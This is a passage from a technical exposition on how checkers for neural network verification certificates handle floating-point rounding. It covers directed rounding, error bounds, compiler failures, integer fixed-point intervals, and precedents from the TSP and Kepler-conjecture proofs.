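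On some processors, each instruction can include its own rounding direction. Intel's manual says that in AVX-512, a family of vector instructions, a field in the instruction overrides the direction set in the MXCSR register. The verifiedby.me documentation of kv, a C++ interval library, notes that this removes the overhead of mode changes. Nvidia's graphics processors offer the same choice through CUDA, the company's programming system. OpenCL, a rival system, requires only rounding to nearest and does not let a running program change the mode.

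The last method computes the inner product once, rounding to nearest, and then adds the error bound described earlier for sums in an unknown order. For n terms, with u equal to 2^-53 in binary64 and 2^-24 in binary32, a slightly looser but simpler form of that bound is

|computed total − exact total| ≤ n·u / (1 − n·u) × (sum of the absolute values of the products).

For n = 1000 the factor is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ in binary64 and 6 × 10⁻⁵ in binary32. If the absolute products add up to 1,000, the error bound is about 10⁻¹⁰ in binary64 and 0.06 in binary32, which may well exceed the margin.

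The checker has to compute the sum of absolute products in floating point too, and that sum has its own rounding error. A slightly larger factor absorbs it. For up to 1,000 terms in binary64, the factor 2^-43 is large enough, and the whole test becomes

accept if T < −2^-43 · S,

where T is the computed total and S the computed sum of absolute products. Multiplying by a power of two is exact unless the result is tiny, and comparing two numbers never rounds. In the opening example S is 2^54, so T would have to be below −2,048. It is −1, and the checker rejects.

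A full Farkas test also has rounding errors in the combined coefficients. To cover them, the checker repeats the computation with the absolute value of every multiplier, weight and bound, and sets n to the number of equations plus the number of variables. For the network with 300 ReLUs and 610 variables described earlier, n is about 1,200 and the factor is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³.

| Method | Extra cost | What it relies on | Result for the opening example |
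|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the mode | about 15 cycles per switch, or more | compiler and libraries that respect the mode | [−1, 1] |
| Stay in upward mode and negate | one switch | the same | [−1, 1] |
| Round to nearest and step outward | a step per result, wider intervals | nearest mode, subnormal numbers | about [−2, 1] |
| Choose per instruction | none | particular processors | [−1, 1] |
| Add an error bound | one more inner product | a limit on n, no fast matrix method | about [−9, 7], with n = 4 |

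Revol and Théveny recommend error bounds wherever a program cannot rely on the rounding mode. Replacing the unit roundoff u with 2u makes the bound hold in every mode, so the checker can compute the sums with an ordinary optimized matrix library, unless the library uses a method such as Strassen's, which replaces some multiplications with extra additions and subtractions. An auditor also has less to read, because a single inequality replaces a rounding direction on every line. Error bounds lose somewhat more margin than directed rounding, but this rarely matters in binary64.

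Interval libraries use a mix of these methods. *A Cross-Platform Benchmark for Interval Computation Libraries* (Tang et al., 2021) compares four C and C++ libraries for correctness, interval width, speed, consistency and portability. One of them, filib++, lets the user choose between switching rounding modes, stepping to the neighbouring floating-point number, and multiplying each endpoint by a number close to 1. Different libraries can return different intervals for the same input, so a checker's documentation should name both the library and the method.

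### Width that has nothing to do with rounding

In the toy network, b1 = x1 − x2 lies in [1, 4]. Since b1 − x1 equals −x2, it lies in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic computes [1, 4] − [2, 3] = [−2, 2], because it treats b1 and x1 as independent and pairs the smallest b1 with the largest x1. All the numbers are small integers, so no operation rounds, and a checker that stored the endpoints as exact fractions would get the same [−2, 2].

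This effect, the dependency problem, can make intervals useless on real networks. In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) propagated input intervals of width 0.02 through six networks. Plain interval arithmetic gave outputs with an average width of 210. Keeping a linear function of the inputs for each neuron, with a new variable for each ReLU whose input could have either sign, reduced the average width to 0.41. For a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, this method reduced the width from 1,088.51 to 1.20 and increased the CPU time from 0.058 to 0.092 seconds. Rounding in binary64 can explain almost none of the 1,088, so exact endpoints would not have helped.

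Linear bounds and Farkas vectors avoid most of the problem because they combine equations before they put in any ranges. A checker can reintroduce it by doing the steps in the wrong order. Take the leaf of the toy network in which both neurons are active, and bound each equation separately:

| Expression, equal to 0 at any solution | Range over the leaf | Multiplier | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
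| x1 − x2 − b1 | [−3, 4] | −2 | 6 |
| −b2 − 2·f1 | [−8.5, 0] | 1 | 0 |
| b1 − f1 | [−4, 4] | −2 | 8 |

The total is 14, so the checker rejects a valid certificate. Adding up the coefficients first cancels b1 and f1 and gives −2.

Moving from binary32 to binary64 makes the interval width due to rounding about 500 million times smaller but does not change the width due to dependence, so changing the precision distinguishes the two.

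### How outward rounding fails

Directed rounding depends on the floating-point rounding mode, a hidden setting that compilers, libraries and threads can ignore or change. Some of these failures produce a slightly wrong number with no other sign of an error.

A compiler can invalidate an interval by reusing a result computed in a different rounding mode. GCC's bug report *Optimization generates incorrect code with -frounding-math option*, which was under discussion in January 2008, describes a program that computes x/y rounding down and then again rounding up. GCC treats the second division as a duplicate and copies the first result, so both ends of the interval are the same. About ten years later, a user of GCC 8.3.0 divided 1 by the binary64 number nearest to 0.2, which is slightly larger than 0.2. The exact quotient is just below 5, and the smallest binary64 number above it is 5, so the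 upper bound should be 5. The program printed 4.999999999999999, which is below the exact quotient, in all three rounding modes it tried. Intel's compiler gave the right answer.

C has a directive, FENV_ACCESS, that tells the compiler that a program changes the rounding mode. GCC ignores it. A reply to Tydeman's (2025) report of a related failure, *0/0 trapping is removed*, explained that GCC still did not support the directive. The option -frounding-math removes the assumption that the mode is round-to-nearest, but a developer commenting on GCC's *Wrong result using builtin rint/rintf optimization in x86_64* (2019) noted that it does not guarantee correct results. Programmers get around this by passing values through empty assembly code, which hides them from the optimiser. A comment in the division report advises hiding both the inputs and the result of each operation.

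The same report shows how misleading a test can be. A Fortran program that added 0.1 and 0.2 in a loop, once in each of four rounding modes, gave the right results. When the four additions were written out one after another, the unoptimised program was correct, but the optimised one printed 0.30000000000000004 four times. In another example, two variables compared equal in a C program, but subtracting them from 1 gave different answers, although the rounding mode had not changed in between. GCC had reused a result from before the last mode change for one of the subtractions.

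Other languages have similar problems. In a Julia forum discussion, *Compiler guarantees for floating-point rounding modes*, contributors suspect that the compiler may move an addition ahead of the change in rounding mode or compute constants at compile time, rounding to nearest. The Julia package IntervalArithmetic.jl therefore mostly emulates directed rounding, and one contributor argues that programs should choose the rounding direction for each operation or type. The numerics group of WG21, the C++ standards committee, agreed unanimously in 2023 to try to replace fesetround.

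Revol and Théveny quote two reports about MATLAB. In 2008 Arnold Neumaier wrote that it reset the processor's floating-point settings after each call to external code. In 2012 Frédéric Goualard found that the rounding mode survived at first, but that later events, such as a call to a nonexistent function, could reset it. The function that reads the mode always returned round-to-nearest, even when another mode was set. *Using directed rounding in Octave/Matlab* (2021) gives a short C function for setting the mode that works for small, single-threaded calculations, and identifies parallel matrix computation as the problem.

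The C standard does not specify how a change of rounding mode affects other threads, and OpenMP, a common system for parallel programs, does not support the relevant features. This problem may therefore appear only when matrices are large enough for the library to start extra threads. A library that keeps the mode can still return an invalid bound if it uses Strassen's method, which computes differences x − z of intermediate results. If z has been rounded up, x − z can be too small for an upper bound. Rump's interval matrix product makes four calls to a fast matrix library and needs the library to respect the rounding mode. A later version makes three calls but assumes that two of them add terms in the same order, which Revol and Théveny say no library they know of guarantees.

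**Flushed subnormal numbers.** Binary64 stores subnormal numbers, those of magnitude below 2^-1022, with fewer significant bits. Many processors have a setting that replaces them with zero to save time. For example, 1.5 × 2^-1022 minus 2^-1022 is 2^-1023, but with flushing on, the processor returns 0 even when it rounds up, so the upper end is too low. Stepping up to the next number gives only 2^-1074, which is still too low. If the checker then multiplies by 2^1023 and subtracts 0.5, the exact result is 0.5, but the computed upper end is about −0.5 and the checker wrongly accepts.

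TensorFlow, for example, flushes subnormal binary32 numbers to zero. A checker that reads binary32 weights but computes in binary64 is much less exposed to this problem. The smallest positive binary32 number is 2^-149, so a nonzero product of six binary32 numbers has magnitude at least 2^-894, well above binary64's subnormal range. The checker can also refuse certificates with nonzero multipliers below, say, 2^-500.

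When a positive result overflows, rounding up must give ∞ and rounding down must give the largest finite number. The issue-tracker question *should we add #pragma STDC FENV_ACCESS ON* describes a test program that returned ∞ in all four rounding modes. When compiled with clang and -frounding-math, the program returned the largest binary32 number for rounding down and toward zero. A lower bound of ∞ is above every finite upper bound, so a checker that looks for crossed bounds would treat the leaf as empty.

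Infinities can also produce NaN, for example through ∞ − ∞. Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so a checker that rejects when T ≥ 0 and accepts otherwise would accept a NaN, while one that accepts only when T < 0 would reject it. The simplest policy is to reject whenever an infinity or a NaN appears.

**Mathematical functions.** The standard's rounding rule covers basic arithmetic, but usual implementations of functions such as the exponential and tanh do not follow it, so setting the mode to up before calling one does not guarantee an upper bound. This does not affect checkers for ReLU networks, which need none of these functions. In the GCC mailing-list thread *weird optimization in sin+cos, x86 backend* (2012), one participant suggested that GCC and its library could comply with the C standard by no longer offering the directed modes. Another defended the modes for basic arithmetic,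 where the implementation had no problems apart from the division bug. Tang et al. note that the geometry library CGAL does not support such functions in its intervals. RLibm's default functions switch to nearest for their own calculations and then back, and *RLibm-MultiRound* describes versions that round correctly in whatever mode the program uses.

A checker can test for each failure at startup. The tests must run in the optimised build and in every thread, and must read their inputs at run time so that the compiler cannot compute the answers in advance.

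| Failure | Test in binary64 | Correct result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged or moved operations | 1/0.2 rounded down, then up | 4.999999999999999, then 5 | the same number twice |
| Library or thread in the wrong mode | In upward mode, multiply a large matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 2^-100 elsewhere by a matrix of ones | every entry above 1 | some entries equal to 1 |
| Flushing | 1.5 × 2^-1022 − 2^-1022 | 2^-1023 | 0 |
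| Overflow | largest finite number doubled, rounded down, then up | largest finite number, then ∞ | ∞ twice |
| Inexact functions | compare both ends with a high-precision library at many points | ends on either side of the reference value | reference value outside the interval |

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because GCC compiled the additions correctly in a Fortran loop but incorrectly without the loop. If the checker uses directed rounding modes, somebody should also inspect the machine code of its inner loops. If it instead uses rounding to nearest with an error bound, the compiler's default assumption about rounding is correct, and most of these failures cannot occur. The checker still has to guard against overflow, flushing to zero and options such as -ffast-math, which let the compiler rewrite sums.

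### Two systems from 2026

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses the method of stepping to adjacent numbers. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance under which nearby trajectories of a system approach each other at a guaranteed rate. In one version, a small neural network defines the metric. To prove the metric valid, the verifier must show that a function h of the system's state is never positive in a region.

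The verifier evaluates h on a grid. It also computes a limit L on how fast h can change, and the largest distance τ from any point of the region to the nearest grid point. If h is at most −L·τ at every grid point, it cannot be positive in between. The arithmetic combines several of the methods above:

- The stored binary64 parameters count as exact real numbers, so the claim is about the real-number function.
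- For polynomial metrics, the verifier computes the coefficients in exact fractions and then rounds them outward to binary64.
- After each binary64 operation, it takes the adjacent number on either side as the ends of the interval.
- For functions such as the exponential, it calls MPFR, a library that computes to any chosen precision and rounds correctly in every direction. Large batches use a table of such values with a proven bound on the interpolation error.
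- Any overflow or invalid operation makes the verification fail.

Plain floating-point evaluation may reject a candidate early, but only the outward-rounded test can accept one. Preciado explicitly assumes a correct MPFR and binary64 arithmetic in round-to-nearest mode with subnormal numbers preserved. The published code includes tests of these assumptions.

In a representative run with a neural metric, the grid had 8,001 points along each of two axes, L was 54.02 and L·τ was 0.0191. The worst grid point cleared the L·τ requirement by 0.009. Rounding errors in binary64 are normally many orders of magnitude smaller, so the extra width from stepping has almost no effect on this verifier. Each verification took a median of 11.3 seconds on an Apple M3 Max, while the training step before it took 1.41 seconds. The 64 million evaluations account for most of the verification time. An adaptive method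 that splits boxes only where necessary is much faster. For one fixed candidate, it used 121 boxes and took 0.116 seconds, while the grid took 3.19 seconds.

Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, propose to verify whole networks with JET, an interval constraint solver that runs on CPUs and graphics processors. JET gives every neuron an interval and uses each equation to narrow the intervals of all its variables. From x = y + z, it narrows x to y + z, y to x − z, and z to x − y, rounding outward each time. One forward pass settles the toy query by deriving b2 ≤ −2, as Marabou does. The backward steps also narrow intervals using the output condition. If a query required b1 ≤ 0.5, then x1 = b1 + x2 would give x1 ≤ 1.5, contradicting x1 ≥ 2.

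When narrowing stalls, JET tests whether the midpoint of the box is a counterexample. If it isn't, JET splits the widest input interval in half. It returns UNSAT only if every box ends in a contradiction. If an undecided box becomes narrower than 10⁻⁶ and JET finds no counterexample, it returns "unknown".

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine of the 100 queries in a benchmark from VNN-COMP 2025, with a five-minute limit per query. They turned off the verifiers' searches for counterexamples to test the proof methods alone. Alpha-beta-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT then each returned UNSAT for two queries that have counterexamples. PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over rounding. Its CPU version rounds outward by switching the rounding mode. That version made no mistakes but settled only one query, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the frequent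 switching.

JET made no mistakes either, but it found counterexamples for two queries and ran out of time on the other seven. Since it never returned UNSAT, the experiment did not test the verdict a checker has to confirm. NeuralSAT, which does not round outward, answered eight queries correctly. The paper also does not establish that rounding caused the wrong verdicts, since other bugs could produce them.

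Another experiment compares the commercial solver Gurobi with IBEX, an interval solver, on six equations containing sines and cosines. Three of the six values in Gurobi's solution fall outside IBEX's intervals, by 10⁻¹⁴ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Discrepancies of that size are normal for a floating-point solver and provide little evidence about wrong UNSAT verdicts, which are the concern here.

Tsao and Talbot give two likely reasons for the timeouts. JET breaks every sum into steps with three variables, which makes the problem very large, and plain intervals lose the relations between neurons. Tsao and Talbot plan to replace the intervals with a representation that keeps those relations. JET does not export certificates, but its UNSAT proofs would suit a small checker. The checker could replay the narrowing steps in each box using only the interval rules above. The number of boxes would limit this approach,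 because halving each of 20 inputs once produces about a million boxes.

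## Checking with intervals rounded in integer arithmetic

A checker can round outward without using the floating-point unit. It fixes p binary places and stores every bound as an integer number of steps of 2^-p, so with p = 16 the integer 45875 stands for 45875 / 2^16. For each neuron, the checker computes the weighted sum exactly in integers. It then divides by a power of two to return to steps of 2^-p, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

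Rounded bounds stay the same length in every layer, whereas exact bounds grow by about 51 bits per layer. Integer instructions have no rounding mode, so a compiler, library or thread cannot invalidate a bound by changing the rounding mode.

### One layer

The checker stores each weight w as an integer W with w = W / 2^s, and each neuron's constant as an integer B in steps of 2^-(p+s). If the constant is not a whole number of these steps, the checker rounds it outward. It then handles each neuron as follows:

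1. For the lower bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound.
2. It adds the products and B. This total is exact.
3. It divides the total by 2^s and rounds down.
4. For the upper bound, it swaps the two input bounds and rounds up.
5. If the neuron has a ReLU, it replaces negative results with 0.

For example, the binary32 number nearest to a weight of 0.3 is 5033165 / 2^24, so W is 5033165 and s is 24. With p = 16, an input of 0.7 lies between 45875 and 45876 steps of 2^-16, because 0.7 × 2^16 is 45875.2. Multiplying W by these bounds gives 230,896,444,375 and 230,901,477,540. Dividing by 2^24 gives about 13762.50, which rounds down to 13762, and about 13762.80, which rounds up to 13763. The result is [13762, 13763] / 2^16, or about [0.20999, 0.21001].

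Negative totals need more care because the division operator in C rounds toward zero. With a weight of −0.3, the quotients are about −13762.80 and −13762.50, and the correct result is [−13763, −13762]. C division would return −13762 for the lower end, which is too high. Shifting right by s bits rounds down on ordinary processors, but C leaves the result for negative numbers to the compiler. C++ has required rounding down since 2020. Integer division in Lean and Rocq rounds down whenever the divisor is positive. Rounding a up is the same as computing −floor(−a), so an auditor has only one rounding function to read.

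### Why the bounds hold

Suppose each input's true value x_j lies between L_j / 2^p and U_j / 2^p. For a positive weight, w_j·x_j is at least w_j·L_j / 2^p. For a negative weight, multiplication reverses the inequalities, so w_j·x_j is at least w_j·U_j / 2^p. Adding these lower bounds and the constant shows that the neuron's exact total is at least S / 2^(p+s), where S is the integer from step 2. Rounding down never increases a number, so floor(S / 2^s) / 2^p is a valid lower bound on the total.

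The upper bound follows with the inequalities reversed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both bounds gives valid bounds on its output. By induction over the layers, the bounds hold for the whole network.

To check this argument, a proof assistant needs only the sign rule for products and the fact that 2^s·floor(S / 2^s) is at most S, not a model of a floating-point format. The argument works for every p, so the verifier can choose p, even separately for each layer, and stay outside the trusted base. A badly chosen p makes the intervals wide and causes false rejects, but it cannot cause a false accept.

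Because the checker bounds the exact sum, its theorem is about the real-number network only.

### Overflow

Both products in the example are below 2^38, so 256 terms of that size add up to less than 2^46. A signed 64-bit integer holds numbers up to 2^63 − 1, which leaves plenty of room. In general, if the weights are at most 1 in absolute value and the inputs at most 2^q, a sum of n products needs about s + p + q + log2(n) bits. For 256 terms and inputs up to about 1,000 (q = 10), this gives:

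| Places in the weights (s) | Places in the bounds (p) | Length of the sum | Integer size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 58 bits | 64 bits |
| 43 | 16 | 77 bits | 128 bits |
| 43 | 32 | 93 bits | 128 bits |
| 43 | 64 | 125 bits | 128 bits |

Many binary32 weights are not multiples of 2^-24, so the first row rarely applies unless the checker rounds the weights too. Rounding them outward to 24 binary places could move an endpoint of one neuron's interval by 2^-24 × 2^10 × 2^8, or about 0.016. A 128-bit total lets the checker keep every weight above 2^-20 exactly, and common processors multiply two 64-bit integers into a 128-bit result in one instruction. In the last row the bounds have 74 bits, so each product takes two such multiplications.

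Floating-point overflow produces an infinity that a checker can detect, but on most processors integers that overflow wrap around. In signed 64-bit arithmetic, an upper bound of 2^63 becomes −2^63, and a checker that accepts any total below zero would accept it. The problem is worse in C, where the result of signed overflow is undefined and the compiler may assume that it never happens.

The checker therefore needs an argument that no total can leave the range. The argument has to hold for every certificate, including malicious ones, because some of the bounds and multipliers come from the certificate. It is enough to show that

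|B| + sum over j of |W_j| · max(|L_j|, |U_j|) < 2^63.

Every partial sum is then also in range, whatever the order of addition. To confirm this without risking an overflow in the test itself, the checker can add the bit lengths of the number of terms, the largest |W_j| and the largest bound in absolute value. If the bit lengths total at most 62, the products add up to less than 2^62, and a constant below 2^62 keeps the total below 2^63. For 256 terms like the one in the example, the bit lengths are 9, 23 and 16, which total 48. If the test fails, the checker rejects the certificate or switches to longer integers.

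Once overflow is ruled out, integer addition gives the same total in any order, so a program can divide a sum among vector instructions or threads and get identical bounds on every machine. Proof assistants provide integers of unlimited length, which need no overflow argument but run more slowly.

### Choosing the number of binary places

Each rounding moves a bound by less than 2^-p, and later layers can magnify the shift. Let e_k be the largest distance, after k layers, between a bound in the integer checker and the bound that exact interval arithmetic would give. Let K be the layer norm, the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights going into any one neuron. In the next layer, the old errors change a total by at most K·e_k, the division adds less than 2^-p, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Hence

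e_(k+1) ≤ K·e_k + 2^-p.

If the input bounds are exact multiples of 2^-p, e_0 is 0, and after L layers the error is at most

2^-p · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)).

For K = 10 and L = 6, the sum in brackets is 111,111, so the error is at most about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ for p = 32 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for p = 64. With the 16 places of the worked example, it could reach 1.7, which is too large for checking most properties. If the input bounds also need rounding, the sum gains the term K^L, and keeping the same error bound requires another three or four binary places for K = 10. When the layers have different norms, products of the later layers' norms replace the powers of K.

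A verifier can turn this around and choose p from the margin. Suppose rounding may use up a tenth of the margin. The smallest suitable p for six layers is:

| Margin | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 27 | 44 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 34 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 41 | 57 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 50 | 67 |

Each extra decimal digit of margin requires about 3.3 more binary places. These figures are pessimistic because they assume that every error grows by the full factor K in every layer. The same weights can also widen the input intervals. In the worst case, six layers with K = 10 would widen an input interval from 0.02 to 20,000, so extra binary places rarely help when plain intervals are too wide.

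Farkas tests avoid this growth because they do not pass results from layer to layer. Consider the network with 300 ReLUs and 610 variables, with 50 neurons per layer, weights and multipliers of at most 1 in absolute value, and variables up to about 1,000. If the multipliers and the variables' bounds have 32 binary places and the weights have 43, an exact total can need 133 bits, too many for a 128-bit integer. Rounding each combined coefficient outward to 48 places reduces this to 106 bits. The rounding raises the total by at most 610 × 2^10 × 2^-48, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

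Such a checker should run at close to floating-point speed. If a 64-bit multiplication and a 128-bit addition together take two nanoseconds, checking an average ACAS Xu proof tree takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with the 0.2 seconds estimated earlier for floating point.

### A tour through 85,900 cities

The method has a well-documented precedent in the travelling-salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest closed tour through a set of cities. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a certificate that a tour of length 142,382,641 is the shortest for a well-known test problem. Finding the proof took more than 136 years of processor time.

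The certificate contains the tour and a search tree, with a linear program for each leaf. A variable x_e for each pair of cities is 1 if the tour travels directly between them and 0 if not, but the linear program only requires x_e to lie between 0 and 1. For each leaf, the certificate supplies multipliers for constraints such as "exactly two tour edges meet at each city". The checker subtracts the weighted constraints from the length of each edge and tests the sign of the remainder, as before. A negative remainder lowers the bound by at most its absolute value, because x_e is at most 1.

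The checker stores the multipliers as fixed-point numbers with 32 bits before the point and 32 after. The constraints have small integer coefficients and the distances are integers, so the check mostly adds and subtracts these numbers. It never has to round, only test for overflow. Tour lengths are also integers, so a lower bound above 142,382,640 in every leaf proves that no tour is shorter than 142,382,641. A neural network checker cannot avoid rounding so easily, because its weights are fractions and every product adds binary places.

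The checker is a C program of 6,646 lines and uses no linear programming solver. The certificate takes up 32.2 megabytes, or 8.1 when compressed. Running times on a 2.4 GHz processor were:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Matching constraints to known types | 1.8 seconds |
| Proving 826 constraints of unknown type | 568.5 hours |
| Checking all 3.7 billion edges and eliminating most of them | 1,465.6 seconds |
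| Computing the lower bounds at the leaves | 69.9 seconds |

The checker spends nearly all its time showing that the extra constraints hold for every tour, which it does by solving a small travelling-salesman problem for each constraint. Faster arithmetic at the leaves would therefore not have noticeably reduced the total time. The certificate could include proofs of these constraints, as it does for five of the hardest, but Applegate and colleagues note that this would greatly increase its size. Marabou's lemmas involve a similar choice between checking time and certificate size.

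### Linear programs in the proof of the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Ferguson and Hales's 1998 proof relied on large computer calculations, and its referees could not check all of it. The Flyspeck project rebuilt the proof in proof assistants. One part of the proof uses linear programs to rule out possible counterexamples, and project members built two checkers for that part that handle rounding differently.

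In *Flyspeck II*, Obua and Nipkow (2009) worked in Isabelle/HOL and represented numbers as dyadic rationals of any length. They rejected general fractions because adding them takes a lot of computation. The proof needed approximations for π anyway, so they replaced every real number with an interval between two dyadic rationals, and the constraint matrix A with a pair of matrices that have A between them.

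Their theorem is the sign test for such matrices. If a leftover coefficient s lies in [s1, s2] and its variable x in [x1, x2], the largest possible s·x is at most

s2⁺·x2⁺ + s1⁺·x2⁻ + s2⁻·x1⁺ + s1⁻·x1⁻,

where a⁺ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, and a⁻ is a if a is negative and 0 otherwise. For s in [−2, 1] and x in [−1, 3], the formula gives 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5, while the true maximum is 3. It is looser than taking the largest of the four products of the ends, but it also works for whole matrices at once, which suits a proof in matrix algebra. Proving the matrix operations correct was not hard. Students in an introductory Isabelle course did it within four weeks as a final assignment, with some help.

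Running the computation inside the proof assistant was harder. Isabelle's standard rewriting tool took about 23,000 times as long as a handwritten program to compute the factorial of 1,280. With Obua's library, which compiles Isabelle theorems to machine code, the computation took only 1.3 times as long as the handwritten program. The library bypasses Isabelle's kernel, the small core that normally checks every step, and nobody had verified the library itself.

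With it, Obua and Nipkow ruled out 2,504 of the 2,771 cases. Each case took between 8.4 and 67 minutes, and all of them together took about 40 days of processor time. Most of this time went into generating the linear programs, approximating their coefficients and computing ranges for the variables.

Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, describe the second checker, a procedure by Alexey Solovyev and Thomas Hales in the proof assistant HOL Light. It rounds outward only once, when the data enter. For example, the constraints

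x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0

imply x − 1.42·y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6. Raising 1.41421… to 1.42 is safe because y is never negative. After multiplication by a power of ten, all the coefficients are integers.

The checker then uses the equality form of the Farkas test. An external solver finds approximate multipliers, and a separate program repairs them so that each variable's coefficients sum to exactly zero. In the example, with upper bounds of 10 added for x and y, the repaired multipliers are 0.704 and 1 for the two main constraints, 1.705 for x ≥ 5, 0.001 for x ≤ 10 and 0.00032 for y ≥ 0. The coefficient of x is 0.704 + 1 − 1.705 + 0.001 = 0, and that of y is −0.99968 + 1 − 0.00032 = 0. The constraints therefore imply 0 ≤ −0.2974, a contradiction.

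The multipliers 0.001 and 0.00032 serve the same purpose as the sign test's correction, but an untrusted program computes them in advance. The verified procedure only adds integer inequalities and checks the result. This works well for coefficients with two decimal places. Neural network weights may have 43 binary places, so multipliers that cancel exactly would be much longer, and applying the correction in the checker is simpler.

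The HOL Light procedure checked 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours on a 2.4 GHz computer, or 1.25 seconds each, not counting the time to compute the multipliers. At the same rate, a Marabou proof tree with 13,000 leaves would take about four and a half hours. This estimate is rough because the linear programs differ in size, but it gives an idea of how long checking takes when each arithmetic step runs through a proof assistant's kernel.

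### Short numbers for the nonlinear inequalities

Flyspeck also had to prove more than 23,000 nonlinear inequalities, and for these it used intervals throughout. Its definition of interval addition deliberately allows the sum of [a1, b1] and [a2, b2] to be any [a, b] with a ≤ a1 + a2 and b ≥ b1 + b2. The soundness proof therefore does not depend on how the program rounds, and the precision can vary from one calculation to the next. An unverified search looks for the lowest precision at which each proof still succeeds. This is like choosing p from the margin, except that the search finds the precision by trial.

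HOL Light builds these numbers from natural numbers, and every arithmetic result is a theorem. In *Formal Computations and Methods*, Solovyev (2013) developed the efficient arithmetic used in both kinds of check. HOL Light normally writes natural numbers in base 2, and the project sped up the arithmetic by allowing other bases. Checking the nonlinear inequalities still took about 5,000 processor-hours, an average of about 13 minutes each. A second run on other machines took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. Hales and colleagues describe the formal checks as much slower than the original C++ code, which used the processor's floating-point unit.

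A few digits are often enough. One published example works with about three decimal digits and proves that x − arctan(x) is at least 0.108 on the interval [1, 2]. A few of the inequalities have no margin, because the function reaches exactly 0 at a corner of its domain. In those cases, the proof computes the value at the corner in exact arithmetic, uses intervals near the corner to show that the function decreases away from it, and uses intervals elsewhere to show that the function is negative. A neural network checker could use the same method for a property that holds with equality at one point.

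### Interval libraries in proof assistants

A developer who wants a verified checker can start from an existing library of interval arithmetic. The Gappa tool, for example, proves bounds on numerical expressions and exports the proofs. *Certification of bounds on expressions involving rounded operators*, by Daumas and Melquiond, describes its interval endpoints as dyadic rationals of any length. *Certifying floating-point implementations using Gappa* (2008) explains why proof assistants can check such proofs easily. If x lies in [0, 3] and y lies in [1, 2], the calculation [0, 3] + [1, 2] = [1, 5] is itself a proof that x + y lies in [1, 5], and checking it takes only basic integer arithmetic.

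Rocq's Interval library, formerly CoqInterval, automatically proves bounds on real expressions using proof by reflection. Its developers wrote the interval calculation as a program in Rocq's own language and proved once that its results are correct. To prove a particular bound, Rocq runs the program and applies that theorem, so the written proof stays short however many additions the program performs. In HOL Light, by contrast, every arithmetic step goes through the kernel's basic rules of inference.

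Reflection requires writing a program and proving it correct, and both can be long. In the forum discussion *Verified software floating point*, which Irving (2024) opened about his own Lean library, Jannis Limperg put the Rocq library at about 40,000 lines, a third of the size of Lean 4. The Rocq library also covers functions such as the exponential, which a checker for ReLU networks does not need, so a checker's own interval arithmetic could be far smaller. Rocq can also run calculations on the processor's binary64 numbers. This speeds up proofs, but they then depend on axioms stating that the hardware follows the standard.

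Irving's library avoids such axioms. It represents a number as n·2^(s − 2^63), where n is a signed and s an unsigned 64-bit integer, and all its operations use integer instructions. Irving had earlier mentioned a fixed-point version in a thread that Tekriwal (2023) started, though he would have preferred floating point. The package page, *Conservative interval arithmetic in Lean*, lists field arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and powers, all rounded conservatively.

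Overflow in Irving's library produces a special value, and an interval with this value at both ends represents the whole real line. A calculation that overflows therefore gives a correct but useless bound, and a checker built on the library would reject the certificate. The proofs cover the intervals' correctness but almost nothing about their width, so only testing can show whether they are narrow enough to be useful.

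Speed depends on how Lean runs the code. Limperg warned in the same discussion that reflection often works poorly in Lean because its kernel is much slower than Rocq's. He expected it to be acceptable for programs that mostly compute with natural numbers, which the kernel handles with a fast built-in library. Fixed-point bounds are integers, so a checker that uses them should be one of these programs. Irving planned to use the library for the heavier work of drawing pictures of the Mandelbrot set, and for that he would trust Lean's compiler and run the library as compiled code.

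*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a newer Lean library, covers fixed and floating point with the same theory. It defines rounding as scaling a number, rounding it to an integer and scaling it back, using the floor to round down and the ceiling to round up. The scale depends on the size of the number in floating point and is constant in fixed point, so fixed-point rounding is exactly the rounding step of the integer checker. The library includes proofs that its directed operations enclose the true result. Rounding directions and error flags are ordinary inputs and outputs of its functions, not hidden processor settings.

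Addition is simpler in fixed point than in software floating point because all bounds have the same exponent, so the checker adds them directly. In floating point, adding 2^100 and 2^-100 exactly takes an integer of about 200 bits, most of which cannot affect the rounded answer. FloatLib includes shorter calculations that drop the irrelevant bits, with proofs that the results are the same. In tests it ran up to 116 times as fast as Universal, an unverified C++ library, but it was slower than MPFR for binary arithmetic.

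## What to do when a check fails

A rejected certificate does not show that the claim is false. The verifier may have exported a bad Farkas vector for a true claim, or rounding in the checker may have raised a negative total to zero or above. Adding a tolerance to accept totals slightly above zero would make the checker useless. If it accepted every total below 10⁻⁹, it would accept a vector of zeros at every leaf for any claim, because that vector's total is 0.

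The person running the checker should instead find the cause, which is usually one of these:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers read wrongly | checker and verifier disagree on the equations or on the output for a test input | correct the code that reads the file |
| Margin smaller than the interval's width | the interval for the total contains 0, but the exact total is negative | raise the precision or recompute exactly |
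| Flawed certificate, true claim | the exact total is 0 or more, but the leaf has no solution | find a new vector |
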